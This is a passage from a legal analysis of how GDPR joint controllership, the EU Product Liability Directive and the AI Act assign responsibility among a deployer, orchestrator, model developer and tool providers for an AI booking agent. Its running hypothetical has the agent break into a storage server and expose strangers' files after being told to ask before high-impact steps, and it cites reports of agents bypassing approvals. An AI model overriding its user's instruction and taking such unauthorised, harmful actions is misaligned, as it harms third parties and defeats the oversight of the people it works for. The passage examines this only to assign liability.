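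For joint control, the Swedish authority IMY requires the two parties to decide together, for example on which personal data to use and what to do with the result. A shared commercial interest or shared infrastructure is not enough. The British ICO would find joint control more readily. In its table of scenarios, developer and customer may be joint controllers when the customer lacks meaningful influence over the main decisions in the tuning, because their purposes and means are linked in the outcome. If D had the developer tune a model on records of past staff bookings, IMY and the ICO might well classify the developer differently.

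None of this makes the developer responsible for the files at Z, because control over training does not extend to what an agent later does with other data.

### The booking

D is a controller for the booking because it decided that its staff should have an agent for such tasks and gave the agent access to their files. IMY also starts from the position that a customer using an AI application in its own business is a controller. Alice acts as D's employee, so she is not a separate controller.

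The EDPB's guidelines probably make Y, the orchestrator, a processor for an ordinary booking, because D picked a standard service and Y wants only its fee. Y did influence which data the agent would read and where it would send them, by selecting the model and tools and writing the standing instructions, but it made most of these choices for all its customers at once. D's instructions are also loose, and the ICO gives the example of a consultancy that could be a joint controller because it receives only high-level instructions and uses a lot of its own judgement. In that example, however, people at the consultancy exercise the judgement, whereas here the agent does, and in the AEPD's view the agent is a means that D uses.

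A page from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, could strengthen the case against Y. It lists hardware and software among the essential means of processing, which only a controller may decide, while the EDPB lets processors choose them. The difference may not matter much, because the CNIL does not conclude from this that software suppliers are controllers, and its page is about the development of AI systems.

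The model developer receives Alice's details in the text that Y's software sends. The AEPD would call the developer Y's processor, and the ICO might call it a joint controller if the model is closed. If Y had run an open model on its own servers, the developer would receive nothing and have no role in the booking.

The browser provider is a processor if the browser runs on its servers, because the pages and Alice's details pass through them. If Y installs the software on its own machines, the provider has no role, like the app distributor in IMY's report that never gets access to its customers' data. The booking site is a separate controller of the bookings it receives, and Z is D's processor for the staff files it stores.

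### The break-in

When the agent made other customers' documents public, it processed data about people whom neither D nor Alice had mentioned. Nobody at any of the companies decided to do this. The agent cannot be the controller itself, because agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", according to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*.

The AEPD's advice to ask how one would analyse the same job if a human did it is less helpful here. A human assistant who took Z's files for her own ends would become a controller for that use, and D might not be one. An agent has no legal personality and so cannot be a controller, which means that unless a company behind it is a controller for the exposure, nobody is.

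D can point to the Lithuanian judgment, under which the health centre could have avoided responsibility by expressly objecting before the app's release. Alice had told the agent to ask her before any high-impact step, and D could present that as an objection. The comparison is imperfect because the centre would have been objecting to another organisation's decision, while Alice was instructing a tool that D had chosen, and the agent broke in to finish D's task. A regulator would probably treat D as a controller for the access to the files and the resulting exposure, although the words "determines the purposes and means" do not describe an accident well.

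A regulator could treat Y as a joint controller because it gave the agent tools capable of a break-in and left the approval check to the model, and these decisions had a tangible impact on how the agent obtained the data. The difficulty is again that Y had no purpose of its own. Even without joint control, Y could be liable under Article 82(2) as a processor that went beyond its instructions, since no instruction from D covered breaking into a server. Y could reply that its software acted and Y did not, but that is a weak reply from a company that supplies an agent to carry out instructions. If Y is liable on this basis, D and Y are each liable to the victims for the whole damage, as joint controllers would be.

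The same reasoning could extend to the model developer if the strangers' data passed through its servers while it was a processor under Y. The developer would then have to prove that it was not in any way responsible, which is hard when its model proposed the break-in after being told to ask first. Even if the victims' claims against the developer fail, Article 28(4) makes Y liable to D for the failures of processors Y engaged.

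Z stores the exposed files for its other customers and, as their processor, has its own security duty. Since it took industry-standard measures, it has a fair chance of showing that it was not responsible. If it still had to compensate the victims in full, it could try to recover the others' shares under Article 82(5), but not the cost of the downtime.

### Memory

Y's software may keep Alice's phone number or her preference for evening classes for later sessions. The AEPD regards a service as a processor if it links information to a user to save the context. The AEPD expects the controller to consider whether the agent needs past customers' data for future tasks, and to ensure that people can still exercise their rights over the stored data.

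Under the EDPB's guidelines, how long to keep data is one of the essential means of processing. If D can set the period and delete entries, Y is a processor. If Y fixes the period for everyone, Y can still argue that D accepted it by choosing the product, provided that D knew what the period was.

If Y instead pools the memories of all its customers' agents, so that each agent can draw on what the others have learned, D and Y would probably be joint controllers for the shared memory. Y would use the data for its own purpose of improving its product, and D would both contribute data and benefit from other customers' data. The arrangement resembles the EDPB's example of a recruitment service that searched its own database together with its client's CVs.

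### Reuse for a supplier's own ends

Suppose the model developer keeps the text of Alice's session to train its next model. The ICO's position is that a developer that processes data for its own purposes is a controller for that processing. It rejected some respondents' argument that developers remain processors in this situation because their customers benefit from the improvement. IMY takes the same view of a supplier that analyses customers' support requests to improve its own help desk. *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), a note on the IMY report by the Swedish law firm Fylgia, warns that a standard contract naming the supplier as processor for everything may therefore not be enough.

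D's position at this stage is less clear. The ICO would treat D and the developer as separate controllers with a data-sharing arrangement between them. The Like button judgment points to joint control of the transfer, because the shop in that case gained publicity by letting Facebook collect its visitors' data. D's situation looks similar if it knowingly lets the developer keep staff data in exchange for a lower price. D would then have to tell its staff about the transfer and, where necessary, get their consent. If the developer kept the data in breach of its contract, D would have a good case that it took no part in the decision to do so.

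Joint control fits a model supplier better here than during the booking, because the supplier has both influence and a purpose of its own. Regulators are now looking at the practice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises a number of global technology companies for the EU, reports in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* (4 December 2026) that it has recently been in contact with several of them about agents and related model training.

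### A tool that nobody chose beforehand

Y may let the agent find its own tools. Suppose the booking page accepts only PDF files. The agent searches the web, finds a free conversion service and uploads Alice's document, including her card details. Neither D nor Y had heard of the service.

The GDPR assumes that a company plans its processing before starting. Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, and there must be a contract. The conversion service has neither. If it converts the file and deletes it, it still acts like a processor, and the companies that sent the data have infringed the GDPR by not having the authorisation and contract in place. If its terms allow it to keep what people upload, it is a controller for that use. AEPD adds that an agent may give consent or enter into contracts on a person's behalf to get access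 to a service, and so create a relationship with a controller the person never chose.

Responsibility for sending the file is harder to assign. Bristows, a law firm, suggests that joint control between developers, deployers and intermediaries could be a solution when an agent makes decisions about processing, and jokes that it avoids having to answer who decided. For tools found during the run, though, the decision can be identified. Who may receive the data is one of the essential means, and a company that lets an agent pick any recipient has decided that matter as broadly as possible. Y made the open search possible, and D let the agent use it on staff files. Their decisions complement each other, and the upload would not have happened without both. Y can still object that it wants only its fee, but it sells the open choice of tools as a feature, and the case for joint control is stronger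 here than for the rest of the booking.

AEPD would place the burden mainly on D, which must document where data flow and identify each third party's role. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026) reports AEPD's warning that introducing an agent usually changes the processing and requires compliance to be reassessed. D could comply by limiting the agent to an approved list of services. Some company would then have chosen every tool in advance, so the ordinary analysis would apply again, but the agent would be less capable.

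### The body behind a connecting standard

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. The consultancy Access Partnership notes that the Singapore paper gives servers built to this protocol as an example of what tool providers supply. Anthropic published the protocol in 2024 and later gave it to a foundation. IAB Europe became a joint controller by writing rules for other companies' data, so one might expect whoever maintains the protocol to be a joint controller too.

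A protocol for connecting tools only slightly resembles IAB Europe's rules, which governed how its members handled people's consent data. The protocol sets only the format of messages between programs. It doesn't specify which personal data the messages contain, how long anyone keeps the data or for what purpose, and companies can use the protocol without joining an organization. Its maintainer therefore probably has no role under the GDPR.

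That could change if a standards body began to regulate the data themselves. For example, it might require every agent to record a user's permission to pay in a fixed format and to share that record with merchants, and it might exclude companies that refused. Its position would then be close to IAB Europe's, though only for creating and sharing those records.

### When Alice acts for herself

In the original Singapore case, Alice wants the class for her own enjoyment and is not acting for an employer. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a natural person's processing "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Booking a class with her own phone number and card is such an activity, so Alice has no GDPR duties for it. The exemption does not cover the companies whose products she uses. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the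 means for household processing.

The CJEU reads the household exemption narrowly. In 2003 it refused to apply the exemption to a Swedish woman who had published information about fellow parish workers on a public website, and it did not apply it to the Jehovah's Witnesses' notes either. Making strangers' documents public is therefore not a household activity. But Alice is not necessarily a controller for the exposure, because her only say in how the agent worked was an instruction that should have prevented the break-in.

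That leaves Y in a worse position than in the employer variant. No business customer makes the controller's decisions, and Y itself decides what the agent stores, for how long and who receives it. The ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge or skills to govern an agent without help, and stresses suppliers' responsibility to provide suitable systems. A court would probably find that Y is a controller towards the people whose files the agent exposed, even though Y would be a processor if an employer had bought the same software.

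### The likely result for each party

The first four rows below concern the employer variant.

| Role | Argument for joint control | Argument against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (D) | Sets the task, supplies staff data and chooses the agent | Never decided on the break-in, and Alice had asked for a check | Controller for the booking and probably for the exposed files; joint controller where a supplier also pursues its own aim or both let the agent choose recipients |
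| Orchestrator (Y) | Chooses model, tools and permissions, and may fix what the memory keeps | Works for D and wants only its fee | Processor for an ordinary booking, but liable if the agent exceeds D's instructions; joint controller for pooled memory and probably for an open choice of tools |
| Model developer | Its training decisions shape how a closed model handles data | Has no purpose of its own in the booking | Controller for training and for its own reuse; processor during the run in Spain, more often joint controller in the UK |
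| Tool provider (browser) | Handles the data and may keep them | Carries out single commands | Processor, or no role if it never receives the data; controller for any use of its own |
| Maintainer of a connecting standard | Its rules shape how data move between companies | Does not decide which data, for what purpose or for how long | No role |
| Private user | Sets the goal and may add limits | Household exemption, and little say over the means | No duties for her own booking; probably not a controller for the exposed files |

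## Does joint controllership spread responsibility too widely?

For Alice's booking, joint control would probably cover only a few operations, such as a memory Y pools across its customers or an upload to a tool the agent found for itself. Critics of the doctrine expected it to reach much further. Writing about the Facebook judgments of 2018 and 2019, before companies sold agents like Alice's, they feared that the CJEU had made so many parties responsible that people's data might become less safe.

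### If everyone is responsible, who acts?

Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU in the Like button case, asked in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2018) whether making everyone responsible for protecting data would really protect it better. He suggested that a sceptic from the eastern part of the EU might say, from historical experience, that it does the opposite, because the company actually in control can hide behind the others that share responsibility in name.

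The case itself illustrated his point. The parties could not agree on who had to obtain visitors' consent to the collection of their data. The consumer association thought it was the shop's job, and the shop thought it was Facebook's. Facebook argued that visitors need not address their consent to anyone in particular. Italy wanted them to give it to every company that took part, while Germany thought that either company would do. Belgium and the European Commission pointed out that the directive did not specify. An ordinary visitor is unlikely to work out who has a duty when governments' lawyers cannot.

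De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021) also worry about spreading responsibility too widely in *Fashion ID and decisively influencing Facebook plugins*. They argue that if the slightest contribution makes a company a joint controller, the result is a "jigsaw puzzle of tiny responsibilities" in which companies that decide nothing answer for what others decide.

Bobek also proposed a remedy, the limit by stages, which the Court largely adopted. For the stage that the two companies shared, the Court held that the shop had to obtain consent, because the processing starts when a visitor opens the shop's page. De Hert and Bouchagiar consider this fair to the shop, but they also read the judgment as freeing Facebook from the duties to inform visitors and obtain consent at this stage. If they are right, the stronger company did avoid responsibility by leaving it to the weaker one. Their reading seems to go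 too far, because the Court wrote that the duty to inform was "incumbent also on that operator", meaning the shop, and "also" suggests that Facebook had the duty too.

The objection is weaker for compensation. Each responsible company owes the victim compensation for the entire damage, so adding the shop gives the victim a second company to sue without releasing Facebook. Bobek's fear is better founded for work required before any harm occurs, such as informing people or checking a supplier, because each company may hope that another will do it.

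### Where does the circle end?

A second complaint is the title of a journal editorial by Millard, Kuner and colleagues (2019), *At this rate, everyone will be a [joint] controller of personal data!* Bobek had already argued that if a company becomes a joint controller by making the processing possible, then so does the internet provider that supplies the connection, and perhaps the electricity company. Ordinary users would also qualify, because they choose what a social network shows them and invite friends, who then hand over their own data. The Court had said in the fan page case that merely using a social network does not make anyone a controller, but Bobek found it difficult to see how the Court's test led to that result.

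Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Data subjects as data controllers*, describe people whom the broad test might catch. Some engineers are building personal data stores, which keep people's data with them instead of on a company's servers. A price comparison service, for example, can run its calculation on the stored data without the data leaving the store. This is good for privacy, but the owner of the store may become a joint controller with the service. In a smart home, the owner might then owe duties to visitors whose data the devices pick up, and the household exemption would probably not help because the CJEU reads it narrowly. The firm coordinating such a system may also be a controller of data it has deliberately made itself unable to see, and so may be unable to show or delete them on request.

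The example of the electricity company is easier to answer. The company has no purpose of its own in Facebook's processing, since it sells the same electricity whether or not Facebook collects anyone's data. It also has no say in which data Facebook collects.

De Hert and Bouchagiar saw another limit in the Like button judgment, where the Court found that the shop had a "decisive influence" on the collection of data. In 2018 the Court had accepted influence alone, and they took the change as a return to the law's own word, "determines". That limit looks less secure now than it did in 2021, because the later judgments required only a tangible impact or plain influence. So joint controllership does have limits, and the electricity company falls outside them, but a company in a borderline case can't easily tell whether it does too.

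### Responsibility without power

The owner of a Facebook page cannot change Facebook's cookies, negotiate its terms or look at the data. Bobek thought there should be at least a reasonable correlation between power, control and responsibility. He compared a social network to a knife. When someone is harmed with a knife, prosecutors normally charge the person who controlled it at the time, not everyone who has ever used a knife.

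A company without access to the data also cannot perform some of a controller's duties, such as showing people their data, correcting it or deleting it. Bobek found it "deeply problematic" to have the companies divide the duties by contract. That would take a dense web of standard contracts, probably including ordinary users, and people's rights would depend on private agreements they might never see. The doctrine becomes what he called a "judicially sponsored command to disconnect" if a small company can comply only by giving up social networks and plug-ins.

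De Hert and Bouchagiar discuss a more radical proposal, made by Jeroen Terstegge in 2020, to abolish joint control. Each company would be the sole controller of its own part. A website would answer for giving Facebook access, and Facebook would answer for what it did with the data. A client that had properly checked its supplier would never be liable for the supplier's mistakes, and regulators could not fine it for them.

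The main reply is that the page owner can at least choose another service. Yves Bot, the Advocate General in the fan page case, expected customers who may have to answer for a service to demand a lawful one, which Edwards and colleagues recall as a "ripple effect". Mahieu, van Hoboken and Asghari (2019) similarly argue in *Responsibility for Data Protection in a Networked World* that the fan page judgment moved part of the responsibility, and of the risk of enforcement, to organisations that build outside services into their own. They expected these organisations to value data protection much more as a result. Under Terstegge's rule, a customer would have less reason to keep asking questions once it had checked the supplier.

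Mahieu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult. When they studied what happens when people ask organisations for their data, they found that many organisations lack a clear overview of where data flow. A page owner can hardly demand better treatment of data if it does not know what happens to them. Differences in power between the companies also make coordination harder.

Terstegge's rule would also leave victims uncompensated when they can't find out who made the mistake or that party can't pay. The woman in the Russmedia case faced that risk, which Article 82 would put on Russmedia instead. That is hard on the company, but it earned money from the marketplace and she had no part in it.

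Recourse and unequal fines make the rule less harsh for a weak party, but they don't solve the problem. A page owner that has compensated a victim must still pursue a much larger company, possibly in another country, and recourse protects it only if it can pay for the lawsuit and wait for the money.

### Two ideas of control

Whether someone is a controller under the GDPR seems to be a question of fact. Finck (2021) argues in *Cobwebs of control* that regulators and courts have lowered the threshold so far that even marginal influence over the means of processing personal data, such as enabling somebody else to process it, is enough. The requirement that a controller determine the purposes also excludes few companies, because almost anyone who uses a product has some purpose in doing so.

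The Court justified its broad reading by the law's aim, the "effective and complete protection" of the people concerned. A court that reasons this way starts with the person who needs protection and looks for companies that could provide it, whereas a court that treats control as a question of fact finds out who decided and holds that party responsible. The two approaches can lead to opposite results on the same facts. The German courts that heard the fan page case before it reached the CJEU all found that the education company was not a controller, because Facebook alone had decided how its system worked.

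A broad definition of controller also leaves courts to adapt the law later. *Delivering Data Protection* (2020) gives the example of Google's search engine, for which the CJEU held in 2014 that Google was a controller. Five years later, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar found that the law's duties did not suit search engines if applied literally, and proposed fitting them to the company's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The Court implicitly agreed. *Delivering Data Protection* doubts whether such tailor-made exceptions protect people better.

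One can defend the Court's method as having two steps. The definition determines whom a person may approach, and the stage, the degree of responsibility and recourse determine how much each company bears. A purely factual test would also reward companies for arranging to decide and know as little as possible. The second step is the weaker one because it has few rules. The GDPR has no scale for degrees of responsibility, which Mahieu and colleagues list among the framework's shortcomings. Bobek even doubted that joint controllers could be unequally responsible for the same result, since people can exercise their rights against any of them. He was right about what each company owes the victim, but Article 82(5) does provide for unequal shares between the companies.

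The limit by stages answers much of Bobek's criticism, but others have objected that it protects people too little. Edwards and colleagues thought it would be hard to predict at which stages two companies share a purpose, and that people would lose protection where they did not know what a third party wanted their data for. Mahieu and van Hoboken raised a similar doubt after the judgment, according to LSTS's *Commentary on CJEU decision in Fashion ID on European Law Blog*. *Delivering Data Protection* adds that a whole system can affect a person much more than the sum of the risks at each stage. The shop can fulfil its duty for its own stage by truthfully telling a visitor that it sends her data to Facebook and does not know what happens next, even though she learns very little from this.

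### What happened after the judgments

Mahieu and colleagues predicted that companies would demand more lawful services, while Bobek predicted that protection would suffer. Little evidence has emerged since then, and it does not clearly favour either prediction.

Online advertising should have been one of the first industries to change. In *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) describe how the industry sells space on a web page. While the page loads, software auctions the space and sends possible buyers a description of the visitor, which may include the page's address, the visitor's location, year of birth and interests, and codes that identify the person across websites. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius completed the article in 2021, almost two years after the Like button judgment. They concluded that it was still difficult,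 and perhaps impossible, for websites and advertising firms to meet the GDPR's transparency requirements, and they called on regulators to intervene.

This counts against a quick ripple effect. If shared responsibility had made websites insist on lawful advertising, the industry's practices should have improved by then. However, the article does not measure change. It cites findings that at least 28 per cent of page loads sent identifiers to Google and about 15 per cent to Facebook, but that research was published before the judgment, so it shows how widespread the practice was when the Court ruled, not whether it has declined since.

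In 2023 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, ordered the government's press office to stop running its Facebook page. The Administrative Court in Cologne annulled that order on 17 July 2025. According to heise's *VG Cologne*, the court held that only the company operating Facebook was responsible for the processing at issue, not the press office jointly with it. The court also held that neither had to obtain separate consent, for instance through a second cookie banner. *Und man darf es doch* (roughly, "It is allowed after all"), a commentary by Müller-Westphal (2025), places the ruling in the long argument over whether page owners answer for Facebook's processing.

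According to the headline of a law journal's report, *VG Köln* (2025), the court's reason was that a page owner is not jointly responsible if it cannot set parameters and has no access to Facebook's "Insights" statistics. Both factors had mattered in the CJEU's 2018 judgment, so the Cologne court could give weight to the page owner's lack of power and still claim to follow the CJEU.

The ruling's reasoning fits less well with the Like button case, in which the shop set no filters and received no statistics but was still a joint controller. The difference may be that the shop put Facebook's code on its own website, while the press office only opened a page on Facebook's. The ruling could also weaken the ripple effect. If a page owner's responsibility disappears along with the statistics, a platform can free its customers of responsibility by switching the statistics off, and keep collecting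 the same visitor data.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also sued. BfDI's *Judgment issued in fan pages case* (2025) reports that the court dismissed its action on three of four points. A month later the commissioner appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Münster. BfDI's *Fan page proceedings go into the next round* (2025) calls the outcome difficult to estimate and announces a guide to using social networks lawfully in the meantime. Seven years after the CJEU's judgment, a national regulator and a national court still disagreed about who is a joint controller of a Facebook page, which is bad for legal certainty whichever of them is right.

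Companies seem to have reacted in their contracts. Privacy Laws & Business' *Navigating the increasing complexity of controller to controller terms* (2026) notes that EU courts have found joint control more often recently. Many companies may therefore be checking whether their data sharing amounts to joint control and how to adapt their terms, which it calls painstaking. Better contracts may improve protection, but they can also just move the risk of a fine from one company to another.

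In its 2025 Russmedia judgment, the Court showed no sign of retreating from its broad idea of a controller. In 2019 Edwards and colleagues had pointed to a conflict between that idea and the EU rule that protects hosts who do not know that their users' content is illegal. The Court resolved that conflict against the host.

Legislators have not taken up the critics' proposals either. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, did not change the definition of a controller or Articles 26 and 82. As proposed, it would have affected the rule only indirectly, because information would no longer have been personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. Some suppliers that see only coded data might therefore have had no role under the GDPR.

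### Fourteen companies and one booking

The shop with the Like button had one partner, knew its name and could expect to deal with it again the next day. An agent may involve many more companies, and *n* companies form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In the employer variant of Alice's case, the employer D, the orchestrator Y, the model developer and the browser provider form six pairs. If Y's agent can also call ten other companies' services, such as maps, calendars and payments, there are 14 companies and 91 pairs, and a fifteenth company would add 14 more pairs.

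Most of these pairs need no agreement. Y might have contracts with all 13 other companies, leaving 78 pairs with no direct contract. That does not matter if the companies are processors, have no role or never handle the same data. Even if all 14 jointly controlled one operation, a single arrangement between them would satisfy Article 26. The figure of 91 is therefore the maximum number of relations between two companies, not an estimate of how many contracts they will need.

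A bigger difficulty is that the tools change from task to task. If each task uses three of the 11 tools, there are 165 possible combinations, and the agent picks one only after Alice has made her request. Nobody will negotiate an arrangement for each combination. Y could write standard terms in advance for every tool on its list, much as large platforms do, and this might work reasonably well.

It does not work for the PDF converter that the agent finds on the web during a task. Y and the converter's owner may deal with each other for a few seconds and never again. If the owner keeps the files for its own purposes, and a regulator treats it as a joint controller of the upload, the companies are in breach of Article 26 from the start, because they have no arrangement. Bobek's objection to duties that nobody can perform is stronger here than for the Like button. D and Y can avoid the breach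 only by preventing such uploads.

The limit by stages is also harder to apply to an agent. The Like button collected data and sent them to Facebook in the same way on every visit, so a lawyer could list the operations in advance. D and Y cannot know in advance which operations an agent will involve, and a victim needs records to find out which company influenced the operation that caused the harm. The complaint that the limit is unpredictable is therefore stronger for agents.

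Agents also make it harder to avoid choosing between the factual and protective ideas of control. In each of the six CJEU cases, someone had clearly chosen to process the data, and the main question was whether another party was also a controller. A strictly factual test might find no controller for the exposed files of Z's other customers. The protective idea makes D a controller, and perhaps Y, because they put the agent to work and benefited from it. A regulator that wants to help those customers has to rely on the law's aim much more openly than the Court did in the Facebook cases.

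The complaint about powerless parties applies only partly to D and Y. They can set permissions and approval checks, which gives them far more control than the owner of a Facebook page has. But they can't retrain a closed model, and they have few other model suppliers to choose from. They are therefore in much the same position as the page owner when it comes to the model's tendency to ignore an instruction.

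The fear that joint controllership would spread without limit has so far proved exaggerated for business suppliers, since many of them want only a fee and remain processors. Bobek's remark about ordinary users may prove more apt. A private user who sets an agent's goals, picks its tools and gives it a folder of other people's documents shapes the processing more than someone who sets up a social media account. The more choices such products offer, the harder it is to explain why the user is not a controller when the agent makes those documents public.

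AI agents most strengthen the criticisms about duties that companies must perform in advance, such as making arrangements, informing people and checking suppliers. The case against holding each company liable for the whole loss is much weaker, because having one company that must pay in full matters even more to a victim facing 14 companies than to one facing two. A legislator could assign each preventive duty to one company and still hold every responsible company liable for the whole loss. The court did something similar on a small scale in the Like button judgment, when it required the shop to obtain consent but kept Facebook as a joint controller.

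## What do the European product liability and AI laws ask of each supplier?

The EU's AI Act gives suppliers and users of AI duties that apply before any harm occurs, while its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. Both laws assign responsibility mainly by role, so a company can work out much of what it is responsible for before its agent has done anything.

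*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026. Agents already on sale stay under the 1985 directive unless they change substantially, for example through a software update or continuous learning. A substantially changed agent counts as a new product from the day of the change, so replacing the model in an old agent could bring it under the new rules.

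### Who counts as a manufacturer?

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes liability strict, and its Article 4(1) counts software as a product. Under the recitals, software is a product even if customers reach it only through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. Y, the orchestrator of Alice's agent, is therefore a manufacturer.

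The model and the browser tool are components. A component can be intangible, and it can be a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A model on the developer's servers fits that description well. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, but the component here is the software that generates the text. The developer's possible objection that it only delivers text therefore looks weak.

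Under Article 8(1), the maker of the whole product is liable for a defective component if the integration was within its control. The component's maker is liable as well if the defective component made the whole product defective. Y controls any integration that it performs, authorises or consents to, so it is liable for defects in the model and the browser it chose. Y also can't avoid liability by proving that the defect only appeared later, through an update to the hosted model, because Article 11(2) excludes that defence for software within the manufacturer's control.

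Supporting the Model Context Protocol would not make Y liable for every tool that the agent finds for itself and connects to through the protocol. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. If the free PDF converter from the web is defective, its owner alone is probably liable for that defect. Y's own product might still be defective for sending files to such a converter, because the assessment under Article 7(2)(d) includes the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

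Y's position changes if it advertises a tool as part of its agent. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website. The television's manufacturer remains liable for defects in the app. An orchestrator that advertises a catalogue of connected tools would be in much the same position.

The directive does not list the employer D as a liable party, although D is probably the main controller under the GDPR. D becomes a manufacturer only if it builds an agent for its own use, puts its own name on one, or substantially modifies Y's agent outside Y's control and then puts it into service. Filling in a template, as HubSpot's customers do, is probably not a substantial modification if the orchestrator foresaw such changes when it assessed the risks.

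If the model developer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer or from the developer's authorised representative in the Union. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify any of these parties in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If Y builds its agent on a model that volunteers released this way, Y, not the volunteers, answers for the model's defects. The exclusion is less certain for a company that publishes a model for free. Giving a product away can still be a commercial activity, and supplying software in exchange for personal data usually is. But publishing open-source software in a public repository does not by itself place it on the market.

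### Which losses count?

Only natural persons can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property that its owner uses exclusively for work. It also excludes data used for work, even if it is also used privately. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability.

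The first four losses in the table are those of the Singapore case, and the last three are invented additions.

| Loss from the break-in | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Z's lost business during the downtime | No | Z is a company, and the loss is purely financial |
| Z's cost of repairing its systems | No | Z is a company and uses them only for work |
| Exposure of private customers' documents | No | A data leak does not count as destruction of data; the GDPR applies instead |
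| Money those customers lose to identity theft | No | Purely financial loss, though they may claim under the GDPR |
| A customer's medically recognised depression | Yes | Personal injury includes damage to psychological health |
| The only copies of a private customer's family videos, which the agent wipes | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| A freelance photographer's wiped pictures | No | The photographer uses the data for work |

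None of the losses in the original case qualifies. This is a serious limitation for agents that book, buy and write, since their mistakes tend to cost people money or expose confidential information. Victims can still bring claims under the GDPR and national law, which Articles 2(4) and 6(3) leave unaffected.

### When is an agent defective?

Suppose the videos belong to Ben, a private customer of Z, and a specialist charges him €6,000 to restore them. If Ben had kept a free backup, he would have suffered no material loss.

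Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, how it may learn after its release and how other products may affect it. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Y's warning that its agent may take unexpected actions does little to protect Y, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under Article 15, Y cannot exclude its liability to Ben by contract.

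According to the recitals, a product that depends on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. An agent that breaks into a server because a document is temporarily unavailable seems to have a similar defect.

Under the directive, the agent is also defective if the model and Y's software each work as designed and only their combination is unsafe. Y is then liable, but the component makers are not. American component-supplier law also tends not to hold component makers liable in this situation.

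The model developer has another defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect is due to the design of Y's product or to Y's instructions. The missing approval check in Y's software would support this defence. But a court might still find the model defective for overriding Alice's instruction, and hold both companies liable.

Y might also rely on Article 11(1)(e), which exempts a company if no one could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence would be difficult to use after reports of agents bypassing approvals, such as the one IMDA's working group heard. Member states can exclude it for certain products.

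### Getting evidence

Ben cannot see the agent's logs. Under Article 9, once he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable way, and it can take steps to protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile evidence it holds into new documents.

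This rule is weak for agents because it covers only the parties to the case. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, where participants noted that another company may control the logs a supervisor needs. Similarly, if Ben sues only Y and the model developer has the important records, Article 9 does not give him access to them. He therefore has a reason to sue both, even though either could pay.

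Article 10 requires Ben to prove a defect, his damage and the causal link between them, but lets him rely on several presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut. A court presumes a defect in the following cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk that led to the damage.
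- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use.

Once Ben has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his loss if the loss is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, Article 10(4) requires him to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI works or why its workings make his case harder to prove.

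These presumptions are most useful against Y. The whole agent is Y's product, so Ben can argue that it was unsafe without identifying the component that failed. To claim from the model developer, he also needs to prove that the model itself was defective, or have the court presume it, and it may be technically difficult to separate the model's part in the failure from Y's.

### Paying Ben and dividing the cost

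If both Y and the model developer are liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable for Ben's €6,000. Article 14 lets a company that pays Ben recover from the other but, unlike Article 82(5) of the GDPR, leaves each company's share to national law. Ben's own negligence can reduce the companies' liability to him, but a third party's contribution to the harm does not, for example when a hacker exploits a weakness in the agent.

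Article 12(2) of the directive contains a special rule for small software firms. Suppose a faulty file tool from T, a firm with 12 employees, caused the deletion, and Y had agreed when it bought the tool not to seek recourse against T. The waiver is effective if T was a micro or small enterprise when it put the tool on the market, counting any partner and linked companies. If Ben claims from Y, Y then bears the whole €6,000. The waiver does not bind Ben, however, so he can still claim the full amount from T.

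This rule moves the cost to the company that chose the component, which is reasonable if that company can test it and pay. But in the AI industry, the orchestrator is often the smaller company. Article 12(2) doesn't help a start-up that builds on a large developer's model, because it protects only small suppliers.

### Duties under the AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, gives companies duties towards regulators and, in some cases, towards each other, but it does not provide for compensation. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's amended first chapter, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the employer variant, the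 model developer is the provider of the model, Y is the provider of the system and D is the deployer.

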